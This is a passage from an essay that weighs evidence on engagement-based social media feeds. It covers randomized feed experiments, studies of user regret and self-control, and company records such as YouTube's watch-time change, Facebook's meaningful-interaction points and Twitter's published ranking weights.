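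Among those people, switching to the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). For instance, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who kept the date-ordered feed. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in their views. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

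Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts that people followed. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and users who later leave the algorithm still follow the accounts they picked up. In a small subsample, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed would have been 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. This may help explain why turning the algorithm off on Facebook changed so little. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as a stronger wish for control.

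The researchers also recorded what each feed contained. The figures are shares of about 268,500 posts per feed.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Political activists had the largest proportional gain, but entertainment accounts gained the most posts. More than half of the algorithmic feed was entertainment, which doesn't fit the critic's picture of an engagement feed as mostly angry posts. The study didn't measure anger, though, and activists can write calm posts, so the figures are only indirect evidence about outrage. They clearly show that the algorithm cut news outlets' share of the feed by more than half. Date order therefore better served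 users whose idea of a good evening includes keeping up with the news, though the algorithm was better for those who wanted to be amused.

### Whether hostile posts earn more engagement

The comparisons so far show the effect of a company swapping one whole feed for another. To learn whether hostility itself attracts engagement, researchers need to change the amount of hostility and leave the rest of the feed alone. Earlier research couldn't do this. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, for example, describes its results as correlational.

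Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and a post counted as hostile if it showed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to feeds in the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one part, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, and in the other it added more of them. Each part had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

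People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more of these posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American public feeling. In surveys shown in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

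These findings seem to conflict with the other experiments, in which partisan hostility didn't change, but the experiments altered feeds by very different amounts. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent, while switching X's own algorithm on or off only changes the mix of posts.

The engagement results matter most for premise 2, and they are awkward for the critic. Changing the amount of hostility had no statistically significant effect on likes, reposts, replies or time spent. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts didn't attract more than moderate ones. On this evidence, a ranking based on engagement would promote political posts in general, including hostile ones, but wouldn't favour hostile posts over moderate ones.

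The evidence isn't precise enough to settle the question. With extra hostile posts in the feed, people reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in the control group. With fewer hostile posts, they reposted 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group. Likes changed in the same directions. Reposts are so rare that differences of this size could be due to chance in a study of several hundred people, but a company that tests changes on millions of users could detect a much smaller difference and act on it. The participants had also agreed to use X in a desktop browser, and the researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political.

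*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what X's algorithm promoted with what its users said they cared about. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and labelled the posts for 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, such as tradition, caring and personal security. For each user, they then calculated a rank correlation between how much each value mattered to the user and how common it was in the feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

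Posts from the accounts users followed matched the users' stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm amplified among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values (95 percent confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13). The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a similar result for Democrats but a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

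This comparison avoids one of the problems with date order because it measures which posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow were promoted by the algorithm. The values with the largest boost included following rules, social order and tradition, while posts about caring and dependability lost prominence. Outrage doesn't easily explain this result. An angry post about somebody breaking the rules might count as expressing respect for rules, but so might a calm one.

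Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are why engagement doesn't always match people's values. The posts people liked or reposted usually matched their values, whichever party they supported. For the posts they replied to, the match was weak among Republicans and slightly negative among Democrats, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement recorded, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

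A weight like that can put a post with few likes above a popular one, as when the angry post about the school board outranked the wedding photographs because a comment counted ten times as much as a like. Hostile posts could therefore rank well even if they received no more total engagement than moderate ones, as long as they received more of the kind the company weights most heavily.

The explanation remains a hypothesis. The data on individual behaviour came from 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody randomized the weight on replies. An experiment that randomized it would test premise 2 better than any existing one, because it would change only the feed's objective. If hostility fell when the weight fell, the critic could blame a particular choice by the company, but the defender could reply that a company can correct that choice and still rank by engagement.

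### Negative headlines

Publishers can test wording more cleanly than social networks can, because they control both the headline and the article. Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait, randomly assigned visitors to see different combinations of headline and picture for the same article and counted how many clicked on each. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results to other researchers in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*.

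*Negativity drives online news consumption* used these tests to examine the effect of negative words. Adding them significantly increased the share of people who clicked, whatever the story was about, according to the summary in *Manufacturing Pessimism*. Earlier research had not clearly predicted this result. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* explains that some studies pointed to a general human preference for positive language and others to a stronger response to bad news.

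Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole reported in *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* that a fault in the website had probably interfered with the random assignment in 7,004 tests, or 22 percent, between June 2013 and January 2014. Researchers who had used the archive then repeated their analyses, and their conclusions did not materially change.

The headline tests come closer than the feed studies to isolating a cause. Only the headline changes, so the extra clicks can't be due to worse news. Software that picked headlines by predicted clicks would therefore pick gloomier ones on average. But a negative word doesn't always express outrage. A headline about a sick child is negative without being angry at anyone. Clicks are also only one form of engagement. Readers who keep clicking on gloomy headlines may finish fewer of the articles or visit less often, and a company that measured those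 things might choose different headlines.

### Novelty

Premise 2 is weakest on novelty. No experiment described here randomly varied how novel posts were, and by "novelty" the critic could mean that a post is recent, comes from a stranger, covers a subject new to the user, or is surprising.

In Milli's Twitter data, the engagement feed favoured older tweets that had already proved popular. Its median tweet was 15 hours old and had 744 likes, compared with an hour and a half and 39 likes in the chronological feed. This is evidence against the criticism that engagement ranking favours novelty, if novel means recent. The criticism has more support if novel means unfamiliar, since 57 percent of the tweets in the engagement feed came from accounts that users followed, compared with 69 percent in the chronological feed.

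However, both results follow largely from how the feeds work. A feed of the latest posts is bound to be more recent than any other selection, which makes it a particularly poor baseline for novelty. A feed of followed accounts is bound to contain fewer posts from strangers. *Manufacturing Pessimism* repeats the common claim that novel content spreads faster, but that claim is about what people share, not what a ranking selects.

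A proper test would start with one pool of posts and vary how closely each resembled what the user had recently seen. It might well show that engagement ranking favours familiarity, because the software predicts what someone will do from what she and similar users did before. If a person has watched forty videos about boats, it predicts that she will probably watch another.

### Compulsion

The experiments provide more evidence about compulsion, though less than it first appears. Facebook and Instagram users spent less time on the platforms after losing the ranking algorithm, and X users who gained one became more engaged. Both results show that engagement ranking increases engagement, which its designers intended and its defenders welcome. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the extra minutes could come from a boat-building series or from cliffhangers, and measuring time spent doesn't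 show which.

A measure of how people's lives were going might help show whether the algorithm was giving them much more of what they valued or mostly material they consumed against their better judgment. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect in either direction. Seven weeks of either kind of feed might have affected people's answers. But life satisfaction depends on health, money and family, and a person could lose half an hour an evening to the feed without rating his life any lower.

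The X reranking experiment counts against a popular account of compulsion, that anger keeps people scrolling. Removing nine tenths of the hostile posts caused no detectable fall in the time people spent on X, so whatever kept them scrolling was mostly still in the feed. Showing that the scrolling was compulsive would require evidence that people were trying to stop, or would have paid to be stopped, and researchers running feed experiments have rarely asked them.

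## Whether users endorse what holds their attention

Economists and psychologists have asked people whether they are glad about the time they spend on their apps, and in some experiments have made them back their answers with money. The results bear on premise 3, that many users, on reflection, do not share the feed's standard. A defender who relies on revealed preference rejects this premise, arguing that users can stop whenever they like, so those who keep watching must prefer to watch.

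Brown takes his reply from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their actions alone. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. She may like such videos and want more of them. She may think they waste her time but find them hard to scroll past, or she may be watching because she hates them. She may not have been watching at all, because her husband had started talking to her. Software can't tell these cases apart from the twelve seconds alone.

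Researchers can ask people how they feel after a session, offer them a way to limit their future use, or ask how much money they would want to give up an app. These measures can conflict, since someone can regret last night's scrolling, set a limit for tonight, and still refuse fifty dollars to delete the app.

### Regret after a session

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, about 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both measures in the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app.

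This fits the case of Ines and Tomas. She watches for ninety minutes and he watches for fifty, but only he stays longer than he meant to. The study is small, though, and participants reported the gap themselves, so someone who regretted a session may have decided only afterwards that they had meant to leave sooner.

Ahmed and colleagues review larger studies with similar findings. Lukoff and colleagues sampled 86,402 sessions of app use and found that a session's length did not predict how meaningful or problematic it felt. Cho and colleagues found that people rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling a feed or following recommendations. Guo and colleagues analysed more than 34,000 screenshots and found that regret was highest when people strayed from what they had opened the app to do, including when recommendations drew them away. People strayed in about 60 percent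 of sessions.

The findings about recommendations are the most useful to the critic because they concern the feed and not just the phone, but they are correlations. Some of Ahmed's participants described scrolling as a way to put off an unwanted task. A student who opens a feed to avoid writing an essay will probably regret it however the company ranks the posts, and she might regret an hour of tidying just as much.

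### Paying to use less

If people give up money to restrict their use beforehand, that is stronger evidence that they don't endorse it than later regret, because a defender can say that people are always hard on themselves afterwards. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people would make this trade. Economists call a good addictive if using it now makes people want more later (habit formation) and if people use more than they would have chosen in advance (a self-control problem). The experiment measured each separately.

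In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 39 percent reduction. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

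To measure self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to, 89 percent set limits tight enough to affect them, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last weeks of the experiment. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they always stopped when they meant to.

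Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use. To get this figure, they assume that when the moment comes, people act as if an hour on the apps were worth more to them than they thought it was in advance. The two treatments together give the size of this extra pull. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, and the limits cut it by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks, so

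temptation ≈ $2.50 × 24.3/56 ≈ $1.09 per hour.

The model then adds the effect of habit. By its estimates, each minute of use leads to about 0.49 minutes of further use later. Removing 24.3 minutes would therefore remove about 12 more, then 6 more, and so on:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31 percent of 153.

About half of the 48 minutes is therefore a projection that depends on assumptions about how people respond to prices and how quickly habits fade. The projection also conflicts with one of the results. If using the apps less makes it easier to use them less later, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have lost motivation. Another assumption, that the limits removed all temptation, probably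 makes the estimate too low, because most participants could override them. A cautious reader might rely on the 16 percent measured in the experiment and treat 31 percent as a reasonable guess about the long run.

By either figure, people would have chosen most of their use in advance. The amount of overuse also varies widely from person to person. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital Addiction*, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than an hour for another 32 percent. They put the resulting loss at about $20 billion a year across American users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

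Another result supports the critic more strongly. Before the experiment, 42 percent of participants said they used their smartphones the right amount, and only 0.5 percent said they used them too little. So hardly anyone in this sample wanted the extra minutes that a watch-time objective rewards. But the question was about phones in general, and a defender can fairly say that the 42 percent were getting what they wanted.

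The experiment did not vary how any feed ranked its posts, and it took place before short videos became as common as they are now. The 2026 brief calls for research that separates addictive features, which people would choose in advance to do without, from engaging ones, which make people want to allow themselves more time. In the woodworking example, the cliffhangers would be addictive and the boat series engaging. A company that ranks by viewing time promotes both, so the critic would need to know how much of each its feed contains.

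### Quitting alone and quitting together

Tomas could keep strictly to twenty minutes a night and still wish the app had never existed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this wish among American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw an offer at random and make it only to students whose stated price it met. A student who exaggerated her price might therefore miss an offer she would have liked.

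The students then priced two other situations. In the first, the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to deactivate in return for money. In the second, all the participants, including the student, would deactivate together, and she could say how much she would pay for this or want to be paid. The table shows current users' figures from *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists.

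| Current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average price for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price for quitting when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment offered for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the app's presence on campus | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

The first row alone doesn't show that the apps do their users a lot of good, because part of the $55 is what a student would want for being the only person who misses what everybody else has seen. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on an app they wished didn't exist, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason. The defender's inference from use to preference therefore fails here even if every student has perfect self-control. A student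 uses the app because that is better than being the only one off it, but she would prefer that nobody used it, which she can't bring about alone.

The figures are less decisive than the term "trap" suggests. The average value for Instagram is negative even though more than half of users did not put a negative value on the app, so some students must have given it strongly negative values. Most TikTok users would pay for four weeks without it on campus, but only a third would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some wanted a break from the app rather than its permanent removal.

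Students might also have expected their friends to move to another app. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people value other social apps substantially more when everyone leaves TikTok at once than when only they leave. Some of the students who would pay to have everyone on campus leave TikTok may therefore have wanted their friends on a different app, which might also rank posts by engagement.

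Respondents might simply have disapproved of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same exercise with map apps and found no sign of a trap. Only 5 percent of respondents wanted a world without map apps, so a general dislike of digital products is an unlikely explanation. The result is weaker evidence against disapproval of other people's scrolling, since few people mind others looking up directions. The difference matters to a liberal because neutrality gives no special weight to a student's opinion that TikTok is bad for her classmates, whereas feeling left out is a complaint about her own life.

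The trap also doesn't depend on how the company ranks posts. A chronological Instagram would presumably create the same trap if everyone used it. The 2023 draft of the paper reports that among people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, 44 percent would prefer a world without those brands. The study does more to weaken the defence from revealed preference than to establish premise 3, because students can prefer a world without Instagram and still have no objection to the standard used to rank its posts.

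### Reasons to distrust second thoughts

What people say about their own habits may be no better evidence of what they want than what they do. Most people know they are supposed to want less screen time, and a survey makes it easy to say they do. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, only 23 percent of participants were at first moderately or very interested in setting limits, but 89 percent set them after a survey asked about their ideal use and walked them through the settings. The researchers expect the limits would have had less effect without this help. They also wonder why, if people want such tools, only 5 percent of their original sample already used one.

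Social approval doesn't explain everything, because most of the group still had their limits six weeks after the last survey and had been willing to give up money for them. Social approval is a bigger worry when people give up nothing by answering. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young American adults to design news feeds for imagined people based on stated values, and presents ranking by stated preference as a promising complement to ranking by engagement. But it is easy to choose serious news for an imagined person.

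People's values can also be a poor guide to what they want to watch. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which describes a way to rank feeds by users' values, concedes this. A nurse who values caring above everything else may want to watch gangster films after a long shift. This weakens Epstein and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm amplified values slightly at odds with those of its users, because users may not mind the mismatch even if it is real.

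Regret has the weakness Nichola pointed out at Gamaface, that nobody knows how the other evening would have gone. It also changes with time. According to research that Ahmed and colleagues cite, people regret actions more in the short run and inaction more in the long run. If surveyed at midnight, Tomas would say he is annoyed about the videos. In twenty years he might regret the unfinished boat, or having spent so few evenings doing nothing in particular.

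He might be right to. People value indulgence, and a person whose days are full of duties may want an hour that serves no purpose. In the 2020 experiment, people who gave up nearly an hour a day in return for payment scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly. The hour they gave up doesn't seem to have been very valuable to them or very harmful.

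### Which preference should count

Even if better surveys showed that Tomas would always say he wants to stop after twenty minutes, anyone who thinks the feed should respect that wish would still have to explain why it should count for more than his wish for the next video.

Brown draws his explanation from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people's will is their own when they act on a desire they endorse. An addict who hates his addiction is more like a bystander to the forces that move him. Brown's own example is a lawyer who took up law to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to go to work enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

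Reflection can create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Brown allows that the lawyer's frustration might begin only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Asking someone whether last night's scrolling was worthwhile could have the same effect. Some philosophers, following Nietzsche, doubt that there is a fixed inner self to consult. Brown accepts that people partly make themselves, but replies that they need to understand themselves to do it well. That is a good reason to reflect, but it doesn't show that people had the preference before they were asked.

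Another difficulty is that there may not be two selves to choose between. Kleinberg's model treats self-control as a struggle between two systems, but Ahmed and colleagues favour a psychological theory in which a person makes a single, continuing comparison of reward, effort and what else she could be doing. On this theory, Tomas at noon and Tomas at minute 35 are the same man weighing the same things in different circumstances, so we would need a reason to think noon is the better time to ask him.

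The usual answer is that Tomas is calm, informed and free of pressure at noon. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that favoring these conditions is itself a preference about how to decide. It adds that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Someone who admires spontaneity might think that people show what they care about when they aren't deliberating, and no fact about Tomas's screen time would prove her wrong.

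Allcott and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their limits. Some participants could override a limit immediately, so they could decide in the moment. Others couldn't override it at all, so the limit they had set the day before stood. The rest had to wait two, five or twenty minutes. The researchers reason that a short wait may be enough if temptation passes quickly, and that a limit nobody can relax may hold people to choices they come to regret. Experiments can show how each delay changes behaviour, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the earlier choice.

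The critic can avoid part of this dispute, because premise 3 is only that many users do not *share* the standard. People share a standard if they judge by it, so users' considered judgment is the right evidence of whether they share this one, whether or not it ought to govern what they watch. Patten's neutrality likewise protects the conceptions of the good that people hold, and a lapse at minute 35 isn't one. But it doesn't follow that a company should rank by considered judgment instead. A feed that always held users to their plans would treat people who like to follow their mood much as the watch-time feed treats Tomas.

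## Company records and audits of working systems

Large platforms have tried for more than a decade to measure something closer to what their users would endorse. Their announcements, engineering papers and leaked memos record which measures they chose, why, and what happened. These records are a skewed sample, because companies tend to publish flattering results and whistleblowers leak what alarms them. But they describe experiments on millions of people that no outsider could run.

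### YouTube's changes of measure

In 2011 YouTube's recommender maximized clicks. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over search and recommendations that year, came to think this rewarded deception, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). A user looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try more videos, and the software counted each click as a success even when the video was a disappointment.

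On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding measure instead. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. Views fell by about 20 percent in a day. One creator called Goodrow to say he would have to go back to work. But just as many people visited the site as before, and they watched for longer.

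In a follow-up post, YouTube justified the change by saying that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and brought in more revenue. It added that the software now favoured videos that lengthened the whole session, and that YouTube was still far behind television in hours watched. The company was therefore claiming that its measure tracked what was good for viewers as well as what was profitable, and Tomas's evening puts the first claim in doubt.

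Writing for YouTube, Goodrow later described a similar evening of his own, when he stayed up late watching random videos though he could have been learning a language. He said the company didn't want viewers to regret their time. YouTube therefore asks some users to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Since most people never answer, a model predicts their ratings, and engineers check its predictions against survey answers they had withheld from it. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommender had begun to "focus on satisfaction" in 2016.

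Star ratings for individual videos detect a bad video better than they detect a session that went on too long. Tomas might give five stars to every boat video he watches and still wish he had stopped at minute 20. All fifty minutes would then count as valued, just as they do when the company measures only watch time. To detect his regret, the company would have to ask about the whole session.

YouTube's engineers also have to decide how satisfaction trades off against everything else. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, described a YouTube system with several competing objectives, and according to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) engineers tuned the weights between them by hand. A newer system, which Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe, makes one objective primary and sets a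 floor under each of the others:

maximize *J*₁ subject to *J*ₖ ≥ *β*ₖ for every secondary objective *k*.

Here *J*₁ is users' long-run satisfaction with what they watch. The paper doesn't name the secondary objectives. Engineers use live experiments to tune how strongly each one constrains the system. When they combined the objectives with fixed weights, one change to the model's design moved a secondary measure by 13.15 percent, compared with 1.46 percent for the same change under the new method. Engineers still choose the trade-off, which the software then maintains.

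The same system gives leaving a value, which simple watch-time ranking does not. It orders videos by

[P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × (value if the user clicks − value if the user leaves).

P(leave) is the chance that the user abandons the page on reaching that video. The value of leaving is usually above zero because someone who abandons one page may return through another. Wu and colleagues tested setting this value to zero, which favored keeping people on the page. Satisfaction from the page's own recommendations rose by 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent.

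This might help Tomas a little, since a good early exit could lead to a better visit tomorrow. But the formula includes only satisfaction with YouTube, so an hour spent sanding the boat adds nothing unless it brings him back to the site.

YouTube's public account of its recommender emphasizes neutrality. Goodrow compares it to a librarian who helps each reader find the right book, and says that it follows viewers' habits instead of a recipe. In the same post, he says YouTube will not promote videos claiming the Earth is flat, even though some people may find them very satisfying. Human evaluators judge how accurate and how harmful such videos are, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgments to the whole site. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans' viewing of recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent. Goodrow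 told Tubefilter (2021) that responsibility comes before satisfaction in YouTube's recommendations.

So YouTube doesn't follow only engagement or satisfaction. A liberal need not object to this departure, because the shape of the Earth isn't a question about how to live. But it makes the librarian comparison less useful to the company, which can't claim both that it merely gives viewers what they want and that it overrules them for good reasons.

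### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook went further in 2018 and announced a view about how people ought to spend their time. Mark Zuckerberg said that News Feed would favour exchanges with friends and family over videos and articles consumed passively, because research suggested that passive use was worse for well-being. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran News Feed, described a feed "less about consuming media in isolation".

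Here the critic does not need to infer a standard of worth from the software, because the company stated one publicly. A man who would rather watch documentaries alone than comment on his cousin's photographs has a reasonable idea of a good evening, and the company had called his kind of evening worse. But this view was not hidden, and a defender could say that mental health, like protection from fire, is something that people with almost any conception of the good want.

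The company also had a commercial reason, which it mentioned less often. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. They showed that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. Zuckerberg told investors that people who care about something are willing to see advertisements to experience it (Fortune, 2018).

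Staff had a little over a month to work out the points they needed to put the new aim into practice in the first half of 2018, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Metz saw the internal note on "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

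Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for event replies. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment between strangers therefore earned 9 points, the same as nine likes at full weight. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units, so "You should be ashamed, liar" would qualify.

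The staff based the numbers on a survey and experiments. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and learned that who responded mattered more than how. They also studied experiments that gave some people's posts a few more likes or comments, to predict how much more those people would then post. A comment might deserve many points because people value it or because it gets them posting again, but these are different goals, and the survey and experiments can't determine how much each should count. As Metz describes it, the survey also didn't ask about the content of the comments.

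The change mostly worked by the company's own measures, slowing the fall in comments and generally raising the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note that Metz cites, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their feeds. Nieman Lab reports that Facebook had also said in early 2018 that its changes had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users.

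Other results alarmed the staff. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were now its most successful. His example was a list of things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the list or arguing with one another about race. Facebook's researchers found that, across BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers, posts with more negative comments also got more clicks. Political parties in several countries told the company that they had changed their behaviour to suit the ranking. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80 percent.

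These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and a party that campaigns nastily has a reason to blame the software. In Spain, where parties made similar complaints, one firm counted 43 percent more insults and threats on public political pages over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. The complaints are believable because people with different interests described the same incentive, and the points table would create it. The comments on Peretti's list would have earned it up to 480,000 points if all of them were significant and between friends, and 144,000 if all were between strangers.

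Under commercial pressure, Facebook also set aside its belief that passive viewing was bad for people. When staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, they proposed relying on it less and recommending more videos there, even though passive viewing, if harmful, was presumably harmful in India too. By September 2018, the company was using what it called a more balanced strategy in 11 countries.

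The later changes to the weights come close to a test of premise 2. An angry-face reaction, like any other emoji reaction, was at first worth five likes. Facebook cut it to 1.5 and then, in autumn 2020, planned to cut it to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarized a *Washington Post* report, the company's data scientists found that with the weight at zero, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

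If that is right, the old weight had been promoting bad posts without even getting people to use Facebook more. The critic can say that the default favoured anger for about three years, and the defender can blame one badly chosen number, which Facebook fixed while continuing to rank by engagement. I find the defender's reading slightly better, though the published account gives no figures and the outcomes it describes are not quite hostility. On either reading, the weights don't look like a neutral record of users' wishes, because staff choosing between 0 and 0.5 for the angry face asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

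Zuckerberg was less willing to remove a boost for posts that the software expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook dropped the boost for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after false content spread less in tests without it. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, she reported that Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it reduced MSI significantly. Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for well-being but was now protecting it for its own sake.

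### Exchange rates at Twitter and X

In April 2023, Twitter published the weights in its scoring formula. Dividing an action's weight by the weight on a like gives the action's value in likes.

| Predicted action | Weight | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 150 |
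| Blocking, muting or asking to see less | −74 | −148 |
| Report | −369 | −738 |

Suppose the model predicts a 4 percent chance that a user will like a photograph of a dog and a 0.1 percent chance that they will reply to it. The photograph's score from those two actions is 0.02 + 0.0135 = 0.0335. A jibe about dog owners with a 1 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.005 + 0.0675 = 0.0725, so it ranks higher. But if there is also a 0.02 percent chance, or one in five thousand, that the user will report the jibe, its score drops to about −0.001, well below the photograph's.

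According to Twitter's documentation, engineers first set the weights so that each kind of action would contribute about equally to the average score. Replies got a large weight because they are much rarer than likes, not because Twitter had decided to reward argument. Twitter faced a choice like that of Phillips-Brown's editor, who can give every candidate or every party an equal chance, but not both. It chose equality between kinds of action. If it had given every action the same weight, likes would have determined nearly all of the score, and people who like posts without replying would have had more influence than people who reply. The documentation also records that staff later adjusted the weights to improve "platform metrics", so later values also reflected whatever the company wanted to increase.

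X still has to set how much each action counts relative to the others. In its August 2026 weights, copying a post's link counts forty times as much as a like, according to Antipov's headline. The 2023 list had no separate entry for copying a link. A person might copy a link to show a friend something lovely or something idiotic, so someone at X had to choose the number forty or choose the goal of an experiment that produced it.

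### Signals other than engagement

Staff from several platforms and outside researchers met privately for a day to compare what they knew about ranking content by signals other than engagement. They then published about twenty propositions, each with whatever public evidence they could find. Two participants, Jonathan Stray and former Meta employee Ravi Iyer, explained the report to Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*.

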